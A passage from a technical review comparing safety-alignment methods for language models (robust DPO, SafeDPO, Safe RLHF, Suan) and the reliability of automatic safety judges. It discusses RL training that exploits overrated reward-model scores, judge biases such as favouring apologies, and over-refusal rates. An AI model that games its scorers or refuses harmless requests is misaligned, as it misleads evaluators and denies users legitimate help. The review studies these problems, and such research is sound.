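A smaller τ puts more weight on the pairs with high losses. The tests in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* cover alignment with several preferences at once and the OpenLLM leaderboard, which ranks models on general ability. Both versions of robust DPO improved on standard DPO, but neither test is designed to count harmful answers.

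Other versions restrict what may change. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a different mix of prompts. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trusts the prompts and answers and allows only the preferences to vary, on the grounds that more data would reduce the other uncertainties but not the disagreement between people. *TPO* (2026) covers labels, prompts and groups of users together. For labels alone, the worst case has a simple form. If up to a share ρ of the labels for a pair could reverse, the loss becomes

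$$\ell(u) + \rho\,\max(0, u)$$

because reversals do damage only where the model agrees with the label. *TPO* derives a one-sided penalty of this kind. The loss is lowest at a lead of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. That is reasonable if people really disagree about two answers. For a refusal and a set of instructions for a crime, it stops training at a modest lead for the refusal, while SafeDPO's margin is designed to push far beyond it.

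### High losses: bad labels or rare dangers

Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimizing for the worst case, like KLDPO, but the two methods weight pairs in opposite ways. In the batch of ten pairs, Dr. DPO gives the flipped pair 0.2% of the total weight, while KLDPO with τ = 1 gives it 86%, which would make the wrong label far more damaging.

Now suppose the odd pair is labelled correctly. It concerns a rare and severe danger, such as spreading a disease, and the model still favours the harmful answer by 4. The loss is again 4.02, and both methods assign the same weights as before. This time KLDPO concentrates on the pair that matters most, and Dr. DPO nearly ignores it. From the loss alone, no method can tell a wrong label from a correct one that the model has yet to learn. (CVaR over a model's answers avoids this particular confusion, because it scores what the model writes instead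 of trusting a label, but it then depends on the judge.)

Which approach is better depends mainly on how many of the high-loss pairs have wrong labels. Suppose the model ranks 99% of pairs correctly and is wrong about the other 1%, all of them dangerous. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, 9.9% of all pairs will have a high loss because the label is wrong, and 0.9% because the model is wrong. Reducing the weight of high-loss pairs then affects eleven mislabelled pairs for every correctly labelled one. If only 0.1% of labels are flipped, ten in eleven high-loss pairs are real failures that the model needs to learn from.

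Zhu and colleagues put the same trade-off into a formula. The error in a reweighted update is the sum of two parts:

$$B_w = \underbrace{\tilde g_w - g_w}_{\text{remaining effect of bad labels}} + \underbrace{g_w - g}_{\text{distortion from reweighting}}$$

Here g is the update from correct labels with ordinary weights, g_w is the reweighted update from correct labels, and g̃_w is the reweighted update from the noisy ones. Lowering the weights on suspicious material shrinks the first part but can enlarge the second. PORT's theory therefore lowers a weight more when the label is more likely to be wrong, and also when a wrong label would affect the model more. Either can be enough to reduce the weight. When labels are wrong because of ambiguity, Zhu and colleagues can guarantee an improvement if the annotators are less certain than the model, but not if they are equally certain. In practice,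 nobody knows the chance that a particular label is wrong, so PORT estimates the weights from the probability the model assigns to each token relative to others in the batch. This too could treat an unfamiliar danger as an error.

Removing pairs entirely is the riskiest approach. In the work on label-flip attacks, deleting the most influential pairs helped most when the attacker had targeted those pairs, while reducing their weight gave a smoother compromise. *ROPO* tries to compensate for the useful information lost with the pairs it discards. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) filters out the hardest and most ambiguous pairs, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it reports helpfulness 34.8% above DPO and harmlessness 21.0% below it. The abstract presents both as gains, which would make sense if a lower harmlessness score were safer. If a higher score is safer, the model became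 more helpful but less safe, which is the danger of dropping hard cases.

CompassDPO's budget and soft threshold are meant to preserve some of the learning from hard examples. Dr. DPO's results also count against the simplest form of the worry. Dr. DPO discounts high-loss pairs more heavily than DPO does, yet on Qwen2.5-7B it cut the share of HarmBench answers that MD-Judge rated unsafe from 32.5% to 0.5%. But both PKU studies report only how often answers are unsafe, so we can't tell whether the few remaining failures are more severe.

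The PKU data mark each answer as safe or unsafe, so wrong preference labels can be detected with less reliance on the loss. If the preferred answer is marked unsafe and the rejected one safe, a safety preference label is probably wrong, whatever the model's margin. If the marks agree with the preference and the harm is severe, the pair could keep its full weight. This check would catch nearly every artificial flip between a safe and an unsafe answer, because those experiments reverse the preference without changing the marks. It would catch fewer real mistakes, since an annotator who misunderstands an answer may get both the mark and the preference wrong.

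## SafeDPO and Safe RLHF under different judges

Nearly all the harm figures for these methods come from automatic judges, and changing the judge can change which method looks best. The SafeDPO experiments are a good test of this because Kim and colleagues scored the same methods with two pairs of reward and cost models and with GPT-4, and had people rate three of the resulting models. The comparison between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF changes most from judge to judge.

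In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) train a reward model and a cost model on labels like those in PKU-SafeRLHF. Both models score new answers from the language model, which is trained by reinforcement learning to increase the reward minus λ times the cost. Like C-DPO, Safe RLHF adjusts λ to the average cost, but it does so during training. After three rounds, with new red-teaming prompts from the second round on, crowdworkers marked 2.45% of the answers as harmful, down from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B. Kim and colleagues trained their own version with the official code, apparently for one round, and cut the batch size to 8 to save memory.

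### Scoring with near-copies of the training models

Kim and colleagues used two pairs of scoring models from the Peking University group. The v1.0 pair has almost the same training data, architecture and settings as the reward and cost models that guided their Safe RLHF run. The unified pair, which supplied the main SafeDPO results, was trained on a balanced mix of data from all three original Safe RLHF rounds. Each table cell lists the v1.0 score, then the unified score.

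| Method | Helpfulness | Mean harmlessness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.19; 0.00 | −1.00; −0.77 | 45.25%; 45.49% |
| DPO-HELPFUL | 4.85; 10.00 | −3.53; −2.23 | 36.00%; 37.59% |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 0.00; 0.52 | 3.96; 3.14 | 73.00%; 75.69% |
| Safe RLHF | 10.00; 4.23 | 11.82; 3.63 | 91.25%; 88.97% |
| SafeDPO | 1.35; 4.61 | 7.65; 5.97 | 96.00%; 96.87% |

Under the v1.0 models, Safe RLHF scores much higher than SafeDPO on both helpfulness and mean harmlessness. Under the unified models, it scores slightly lower on helpfulness and much lower on mean harmlessness.

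On the v1.0 helpfulness scale, 0 and 10 are the lowest and highest scores in the group, while on the unified scale they are the scores of the starting model and DPO-HELPFUL. Converting the v1.0 scores to the unified scale gives 21.0 for Safe RLHF, 2.5 for SafeDPO and −0.4 for DPO-HARMLESS. Changing the scorer therefore lowers Safe RLHF by about 17 points and raises the other two by about 1 to 2.

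Mean harmlessness follows the same pattern. For DPO-HARMLESS, SafeDPO and the starting model, the unified score is 77% to 79% of the v1.0 score, which a difference in scale alone could explain. For Safe RLHF, it is 31%.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to overoptimization. Reinforcement learning finds answers that the scoring models rate highly, including some that they overrate, and a near-copy of those models is likely to overrate the same answers. DPO and SafeDPO never use the scores in training, so they do not benefit from these errors. Other experiments have the same problem. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the v1.0 reward and cost models for both training and evaluation, and C-DPO's experiment also uses one pair of models for both.

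Even under the v1.0 models, SafeDPO has the better harmless ratio, 96% against 91.25%. These percentages are consistent with 800 answers per model, 32 of them unsafe for SafeDPO and 70 for Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF therefore has the better average score but gives unsafe answers more often, the same pattern as in the invented example of models A and B. For Safe RLHF to reach a mean of 11.82 with 70 unsafe answers, its safe answers must have an average cost of −12.9 or lower. Changing the scorer lowered Safe RLHF's harmless ratio by only about 2 points, so overoptimization seems to have mostly inflated the scores of answers that were already safe.

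The unified models are a better test, but Kim and colleagues go too far in calling them independent. The models come from the same research group, and part of their training data comes from the first Safe RLHF round. Dai and colleagues report that the unified cost model correctly classifies answers as safe or unsafe 85.83% of the time on its own test data. The first-round cost model was correct 95.62% of the time, but only on answers from that round.

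Random variation in training matters less here. Over three random seeds, the mean cost under the unified model was −6.23 for SafeDPO and −2.66 for Safe RLHF, with standard errors of 0.13 and 0.63. SafeDPO also scored higher on helpfulness, 4.38 against 3.25, but that difference is only about twice its standard error.

### The human ratings

Kim and colleagues took the last 100 questions in the test set and generated two answers to each from the starting model, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. Five people who had passed a screening test labelled the answers for safety and helpfulness.

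| Method | Safe answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

Human raters found SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost identical. With 200 answers per model, the 1.1-point difference in safety has a standard error of at least 2.4 points. The ratings confirm that SafeDPO is much safer than the model it started from, but they give no reason to prefer it to Safe RLHF. SafeDPO's advantage is that it takes much less compute to train.

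They did not rate any DPO model, so the 20-point lead over DPO-HARMLESS, the most relevant result for standard DPO, was measured only by automatic judges.

All four judges put SafeDPO ahead of Safe RLHF in the share of safe answers, but by different amounts:

| Judge | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO | SafeDPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 cost model | 91.25% | 96.00% | 4.8 |
| Unified cost model | 88.97% | 96.87% | 7.9 |
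| GPT-4 | 96.62% | 100% | 3.4 |
| People, 100 questions | 93.2% | 94.3% | 1.1 |

The figures for GPT-4 and the unified cost model come from 798 answers per method. GPT-4 marked 27 of the Safe RLHF answers as unsafe and the cost model marked 88, so the two judges disagree about at least 61 answers. For SafeDPO, GPT-4 marked none and the cost model marked 25.

### Why GPT-4 can count safety as helpfulness

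The human raters found the starting model the most helpful of the three. GPT-4 rated it the least helpful of all the models, at 4.25 out of 10, compared with 7.68 for Safe RLHF and 8.14 for SafeDPO. GPT-4 gave DPO-HELPFUL only 4.32, although that model scores highest for helpfulness under the unified reward model.

The judges' instructions account for much of this. Kim and colleagues told the human raters to leave morality and personal safety out of helpfulness. In one of their examples, a user asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. Raters were to label an answer with practical tips as helpful but harmful, and an answer about managing frustration as harmless but not helpful. GPT-4's instructions for helpfulness list accuracy, completeness, politeness and several other qualities, but do not tell it to ignore safety. When a user asked for the best scams, DPO-HELPFUL described eight,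 and GPT-4 gave it 1 or 2 for helpfulness, depending on the prompt template. SafeDPO advised against scams and suggested a side job, and GPT-4 gave it 8 to 10.

The two definitions of helpfulness measure different things, and neither is wrong. On dangerous prompts, the human definition comes close to measuring compliance, so a safer model will almost inevitably score lower. The GPT-4 definition partly counts safety twice, in both the helpfulness score and the safety score.

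The human percentages limit how many answers can be both safe and helpful. If 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers are safe and 49.9% are helpful, at least 44.2% must be both. For the starting model, the share is between 29.8% and 43.0%. SafeDPO's lower helpfulness therefore need not mean fewer answers that are both safe and helpful, though the two ranges are too close to be sure from 200 answers.

Kim and colleagues also tried to separate helpfulness from safety by having GPT-5.1 compare helpfulness only where both answers were safe. SafeDPO won 59.7% of these comparisons against Safe RLHF, 82.3% against DPO-HARMLESS and 62.1% against DPO-HELPFUL. This removes the penalty for unsafe answers, but the judge may still favour the more cautious answer.

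The gap between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 three templates for comparing each method's answers with the starting model's. SafeDPO's harmlessness win rate was 2.8 points above Safe RLHF's with the first template, 5.1 with the second and 18.8 with the third.

### How reliable language models are as safety judges

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,303 pairs of answers, each with three human labels. The models agreed with the human majority on which answer was safer 62% to 71% of the time. Human agreement can be similarly low. The crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF project agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time, though on different data.

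More seriously, the judges reacted to wording that has nothing to do with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked which version was safer. The right verdict is a tie, since any harmful content is still there, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology. In comparisons between two different models, adding the apology to one model's answers raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 13 with GPT-4o. Changing the order of the two answers shifted some win rates by almost 30 points. Making answers longer without changing their meaning moved win rates by only 2.5 points or less.

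Safety training changes this kind of wording because it teaches models to refuse, so a judge that favours apologies could exaggerate the advantage of a safety-trained model. This bias could affect the win rates for SACPO, which GPT-4 judged, and for RSA, which DeepSeek-R1 judged. A disclaimer at the end of an answer can bias a judge in a similar way. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a judge that accepted step-by-step instructions for an unauthorized deepfake advertisement because the answer closed with a short discussion of ethics.

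Judges can also mark safe answers as unsafe. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, people checked 500 verdicts from a language-model judge and found that it had flagged 43 of 314 safe answers as unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave related but harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. Cost models may have the same weakness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival cost model, criticizes Safe RLHF's for penalizing harmless answers because of the terms they contain.

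The table compares the error rates of specialized safety judges in two studies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used 100 answers, half of them harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used 1,040 answers to adversarial prompts, of which one annotator had labelled 48 as harmful. A false alarm is a safe answer that the judge flags, and a miss is an unsafe answer that it passes.

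| Judge | Study | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Eiras and colleagues | 12% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Eiras and colleagues | 12% | 4% |
| HarmBench classifier | Eiras and colleagues | 22% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | Eiras and colleagues | 10% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Wan and colleagues | 2.0% | 6% |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 0.6% | 44% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Wan and colleagues | 4.5% | 73% |
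| General language model | *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% |

A judge's error rate depends on the answers it evaluates, including their style. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 12% of safe answers in one study and 2% in the other, probably because many of the safe answers in the second were easy to recognize. All eight judges that Wan and colleagues tested passed the same 918 of the 1,040 answers. When Eiras and colleagues had harmful answers rewritten as stories, human labels did not change, but the HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to 36%.

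A judge's errors can reverse a comparison between models. Wan and colleagues found similar rates of harmful answers from Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% with the HarmBench classifier, and 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI Moderation. HarmBench missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and reviews, while OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

The judges' reliability also depends on the subject matter. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges and found them more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. They also warn against trusting raw agreement. One judge called almost everything safe, so its safety verdicts on financial and similar advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its agreement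 score after correction for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

The worst figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), in which people checked 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 were. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. Because the answers came mostly from adversarial attacks and had all been flagged once, these figures don't estimate judge error on ordinary test prompts. But the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so agreement between several automatic judges is weaker evidence than it appears.

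### When false alarms swamp a 3-point difference

If θ is the true share of unsafe answers, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, the share that the judge flags is on average

$$p = (1-m)\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this relationship in slightly different notation. When a model is nearly always safe, θ is small and the second term dominates.

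Suppose model A gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and model B 5% of the time, so their true harmless ratios differ by 3 points. The judge misses 4% of unsafe answers.

| False alarms on A | False alarms on B | Flagged, A | Flagged, B | A's apparent lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 4.8% | +2.9 |
| 12% | 12% | 13.7% | 16.2% | +2.5 |
| 14.6% | 12% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 0 |
| 15% | 10% | 16.6% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

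Equal false-alarm rates don't change the models' order but do add noise. In the second row, 86% of the answers flagged for model A are safe. With 798 answers per model, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, compared with 0.9 for a perfect judge, so a real 3-point difference would often not be statistically significant.

Unequal error rates are worse because a larger test does not correct for them. If the false-alarm rate is 2.6 points higher on model A's answers than on model B's, A's lead disappears. If it is 5 points higher, A looks more dangerous than B despite being safer. Given the pattern of errors in *SARSteer*, such a gap could easily arise if A explains its refusals at length and B refuses in one sentence.

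A developer who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{1 - m - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with f and m estimated from a sample of human-labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is close to zero. Reusing one labelled sample for several models also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them.

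The SafeDPO results show that this assumption can fail. The unified cost model is wrong about 14% of the time on its own test data, but it flagged only 3.1% of SafeDPO's answers as unsafe. If the 14% error rate applied equally to SafeDPO's safe and unsafe answers, the corrected share of unsafe answers would be −15%, which is impossible. The model's false-alarm rate on these answers can hardly have been much above 3%. SafeDPO's answers may be mostly plain refusals that any judge would recognize as safe. If so, the false-alarm rate could be higher for a method whose answers vary more.

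This is another reason to doubt small differences. Adding a safety margin to DPO-HARMLESS brought it within 3.4 points of SafeDPO's harmless ratio, and that gap would disappear if the cost model wrongly flagged about 3.5% more of the DPO model's safe answers. A similarly small judging error could erase SafeDPO's 3.4-point lead over Safe RLHF under GPT-4, and the human ratings suggest that the true lead may be smaller.

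SafeDPO's lead over DPO-HARMLESS without a margin is much harder to attribute to judge error. If that model were as safe as SafeDPO, the unified cost model would need a false-alarm rate of about 22% on its answers and almost none on SafeDPO's. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap on the same test was 16 points, and with GPT-5.1 it was 18.5 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The judges may share some biases, but only a very large shared bias could explain these gaps.

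When two models differ only slightly, people could check the answers the judge flagged. The cost model flagged 22 answers from SafeDPO and 49 from DPO-HARMLESS with the margin, so they would have to read 71 answers to remove the false alarms. To find unsafe answers the judge missed, they would also have to check a random sample of the answers that passed. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3% to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,100 safe answers for each model, more than five times as many as the human study included from each model.

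## DPO and SafeDPO rerun by other authors with other settings

If one method had better labels or more tuning than the other, the comparison is unfair even with a perfect judge. Nearly all the DPO results so far come from researchers who were proposing a rival method, and most of them ran DPO at a single setting. Reruns by other groups are a useful check because they change the base models, labels and training settings, but these groups usually have a new method of their own to promote.

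### What a fair comparison needs

All methods should start from the same model and learn from the same information. If a new method uses the safe/unsafe labels, DPO should be trained with them too, for example on pairs in which the safe answer is always preferred.

A comparison is also fair only if researchers try the same number of settings for each method. Reporting the best of several settings raises a score even when the settings make no real difference. Suppose two methods are equally good, and scores from repeated runs of either have a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers report the best of five runs for the new method and a single run for DPO, the new method will lead by 2.3 points on average. With the best of 28, the number of settings that Zhang and colleagues tried for Ra-DPO2, the average lead is 4 points. Researchers can check for this kind of luck by rerunning the best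 setting with new random seeds.

A method that is safer but less helpful than DPO may be at a safer point on the same trade-off, so a comparison needs results at several settings for each method. Suppose DPO scores 6 for helpfulness with a harmless ratio of 80% at one β, and 3 with a ratio of 92% at another, while a new method scores 4 with a ratio of 90%. The new method is 10 points safer than the first DPO model. But a straight line between the two DPO models gives a ratio of 88% at a helpfulness of 4, so the lead at equal helpfulness is only 2 points. The same problem arose in the rerun of CAN, where PeCAN looked either safe or unsafe depending on λ.

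### Suan: the same methods on eight base models

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight base models with DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, also called Suan. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Falcon, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek and OLMo families. They first trained each model to follow instructions, using the Alpaca dataset, and used the result as both the starting model and the reference model for every method. The preference data came from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

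Cherednichenko and Klypa built the DPO baseline's pairs from the safe/unsafe marks, not from the helpfulness or harmlessness rankings. Every pair apparently had a safe answer preferred to an unsafe one. This makes it a stronger safety baseline than DPO-HARMLESS, which also learned from pairs of two unsafe answers. SafeDPO used the same marks, plus the margin and, under its usual rule, pairs of two safe answers.

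Suan changes the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log\cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term rewards a higher probability for the safe answer than for the unsafe one. Adding the constant τ to the safe answer's lead makes training on a pair slow down sooner, whereas SafeDPO's margin makes it slow down later. The second term pulls each answer's probability back towards its value in the reference model, which discourages the model from making both answers less likely. At the chosen settings, τ = 1 and β = 0.1, the two terms roughly balance once the safe answer's log-probability is 2 to 3 above the unsafe one's, while SafeDPO's margin keeps widening the gap far beyond that.

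The table shows averages calculated from the results for each of the eight models. Attack success is the share of malicious prompts that get an unsafe answer, averaged over Malicious Instruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and SORRY-Bench. OR-Bench is a second over-refusal test, with 1,320 difficult but harmless prompts. Quality is a 1-to-5 score from Flow-Judge, a small judge model, averaged over three sets of general instructions.

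| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.05 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.69 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 3.98 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.16 |

DPO and SafeDPO both reduce attack success from 42% to single digits, but both also cause many needless refusals and worse answers. SafeDPO leads DPO by 2.5 points here, whereas in the original experiment it led DPO-HARMLESS by 20 points in harmless ratio. The measures differ, but the smaller lead is consistent with the earlier finding that most of the 20-point gap disappeared when Kim and colleagues added the margin, and with it the marks, to DPO-HARMLESS.

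Even SafeDPO's 2.5-point lead may not reflect safer behaviour, because it comes entirely from models that SafeDPO training seems to have damaged. Cherednichenko and Klypa warn that attack success is meaningless where quality has collapsed, since a garbled answer does no harm. Quality under SafeDPO held up best on Falcon3 and Qwen3, with scores of about 4 on two of the three instruction sets. On those two models, SafeDPO's attack success averages 5.0%, against 3.1% for DPO. On the other six, it averages 3.1%, against 7.0% for DPO, but SafeDPO's AlpacaEval scores on those models are between 2.1 and 3.5, down from at least 4.1 before training. On Gemma-2, SafeDPO training also cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, from 64% to 33%.

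The ranking on over-refusal is also reversed. Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and DPO-HARMLESS 4%, whereas here DPO refuses more than SafeDPO on seven of the eight models. The labels may be part of the reason, because if every DPO pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one, the model doesn't learn to choose the more helpful of two safe answers. But Suan requires no labels beyond DPO's and refuses far less, so how strongly each method pushes the model must matter too. When asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching, the DPO model based on Mistral refused twice in identical words, the SafeDPO model replied that it was impossible, and the Suan model listed some steps.

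Suan is less safe than DPO, with almost twice the attack success. It makes a different trade-off, and we can't tell from its averages alone whether it beats DPO at the same level of safety.

### The learning rate and the β sweep

In the main comparison, the baselines used the default settings from their original papers, while Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings through ablations. They tried five values of τ on Llama-3.1 and judged them on AlpacaEval, Malicious Instruct and XSTest, all of which are also in the main test. This tuning probably gave Suan little advantage, because quality ranged only from 4.51 to 4.60 across the five values. The chosen setting scored 4.60 in the ablation and 4.46 in the main results, a difference larger than the ablation's whole range. The paper reports no repeated runs.

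The learning rate is a bigger concern. The appendix gives a single peak value of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times the rate in the original SafeDPO experiments. Some increase is normal, because Cherednichenko and Klypa stored the models at 4-bit precision and trained small sets of added weights, which usually needs a higher rate than full training. But they report no search for a rate that suits DPO or SafeDPO. A high rate may be especially harmful to SafeDPO, because its margin keeps the weight on safe/unsafe pairs close to 1. The "default settings" were the defaults for the loss, but the training recipe was very different from the original.

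The β sweep on Llama-3.1 is a better comparison because it tests each method at several settings. At β = 0.01, DPO's quality collapsed, and its attack success rate no longer measured safety. Raising β did not reliably keep DPO or SafeDPO closer to the reference model. Suan moved steadily towards the reference model as β rose, and it had better quality and less over-refusal than the other two at every value. These results come from plots for one base model. The sweep compares the methods at equal β, but β multiplies different terms in their losses, so Suan's advantage at equal safety remains unmeasured.

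DPO does not always collapse at this β. In the SACPO experiment, DPO on safety labels with β = 0.01 had the highest harmlessness win rate of any model, and it still beat the starting model on helpfulness in 60.5% of comparisons. A low β weakens the constraint on how far the model can drift, and a high learning rate makes it drift faster, so the two together probably caused the collapse.

### A fixed ratio between two sets of scores

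One table in the Suan paper raises a more serious doubt. Cherednichenko and Klypa also trained the models on 50,000 pairs from Anthropic HH and report the quality of the answers. For all eight base models, DPO's HH score is 0.88 times its AlpacaEval score after PKU training, rounded to two decimals. On Gemma-2, for example, the AlpacaEval score is 3.58 and the HH score is 3.15. The factor is also constant across the eight models for IPO (0.90), SafeDPO (0.84) and Suan (0.92).

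Separate training runs with separately graded answers would not produce 32 exact matches of this kind. The paper does not explain the pattern or where SafeDPO got its safe/unsafe labels for HH, which has none. The HH scores therefore can't count as evidence, and the paper's other tables deserve less trust until someone reproduces them. Cherednichenko and Klypa have published their code and data, so a rerun should be possible.

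### BSO: where the margin comes from

*BSO* derives SafeDPO's margin from a reward with a fixed penalty C for every unsafe answer. The steps are the same as for Cat-DPO's category margins, with C in place of λ_k, and they give SafeDPO's loss with Δ = C. The helpfulness labels depend on the reward before the penalty, so the loss has to add the penalty back as a margin.

For example, suppose an unsafe answer has a reward of 3, a safe one has a reward of 1, and the penalty C is 10. People who judge only helpfulness prefer the unsafe answer 88% of the time. The penalty lowers the unsafe answer's reward to −7, so the safe answer should lead by 8. Training on those people's labels without a margin would leave the safe answer 2 behind, and adding a margin of 10 would put it 8 ahead.

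This argument holds only with the original helpfulness labels. SafeDPO first swaps the labels so that the safe answer is always preferred, which makes the ideal lead infinite whatever the margin. The derivation exactly describes DPO-HELPFUL with a margin, which reached a harmless ratio of only 51.63% in the SafeDPO experiments. BSO also swaps and drops pairs, because training directly with a large C is unstable. The derivation therefore explains the form of the margin but not SafeDPO's performance at Δ = 10.

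BSO also generalizes the loss. In SafeDPO, the weight of a pair can never exceed 1. BSO's default version uses

$$W = \frac{R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}}{4}, \qquad R = e^{-u + C(h_l - h_w)}$$

where u is again the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, and h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. This weight has no upper limit. At the settings for the main runs, C = 30 and λ = 0.2, this formula gives a safe/unsafe pair an initial weight of about 10¹⁵, compared with 0.5 for a pair of two safe answers. A cap on the size of each update kept training from blowing up. But if the code follows the formula, pairs of two safe answers have almost no influence on any early batch that also contains a safe/unsafe pair.

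The *BSO* experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with two small models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the same unified reward and cost models as the SafeDPO paper. *BSO* compares its method with supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO, but not with standard DPO. In the main results, which are plots, BSO is more helpful and more often harmless than SafeDPO on both models. Using DeepSeek-V4, a general language model, to evaluate the Llama model's answers gave the same result.

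Uneven tuning could explain at least part of this lead. *BSO* reports 13 combinations of C and λ on Qwen but describes no similar search for SafeDPO. At the best C, BSO's harmless ratio was only slightly above SafeDPO's, and both of BSO's scores collapsed when λ was 0.6 or higher. *BSO* reports no repeated runs and no test for over-refusal.

### How much tuning is worth outside safety

Research on general helpfulness has tested DPO's settings much more thoroughly. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. They rated the results on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into a chance of winning. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting was 295 points above the worst, enough to win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's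 entire gain over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than it was before training.

Good settings did not transfer reliably either. Mahadik and colleagues applied the best of nine settings for one preference dataset to another dataset, where it was the worst of the nine on the two largest models. The main Suan comparison used published defaults for eight model families, which could therefore have put the baselines at a large disadvantage. On the first dataset, the best β by average score was 0.01 at every model size, the value at which DPO collapsed in the Suan sweep. Each setting had only one training run, so chance accounts for some of these differences.

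Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO. For most methods they tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates, and the whole project took about 651 GPU-days. On a Reddit summarization task, seven of the tuned methods had win rates between 90% and 93%, and the eighth, ASFT, had 87%. Tuning β alone raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points, so an experiment that left β at 1 would have greatly exaggerated the gap between ASFT and the other methods.

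Some differences remained after tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult general instructions, the four methods that train on the gap between two answers scored 19.0% to 21.5%, while the four that train on each answer separately scored 13.5% to 17.3%. DPO is in the first group, where the margins of error, about 2 points, overlap. SafeDPO, C-DPO and Cat-DPO also train on the gap, so these results give no reason to expect a large benefit from small changes to that part of the loss.

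Gorbatovski and colleagues tested DPO in four setups and found that the best β was 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.003. They also tested 0.1, which was never the best. The DPO baselines in the safety experiments usually use 0.1, including those of C-DPO, SafeDPO, Ra-DPO and ShaPO. The best β for safety may differ from the values Gorbatovski and colleagues found, but 0.1 is not necessarily a tuned value.

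Fewer papers repeat runs than search over settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 variants on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five random seeds per method. After correction for the number of tests, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The methods may still differ, because two methods that vary as much between runs as DPO did would need a gap of about 6 points to pass the corrected test, and the best variant led DPO by 4.1 points. Li also used one learning rate for all the variants rather than tuning each one individually.

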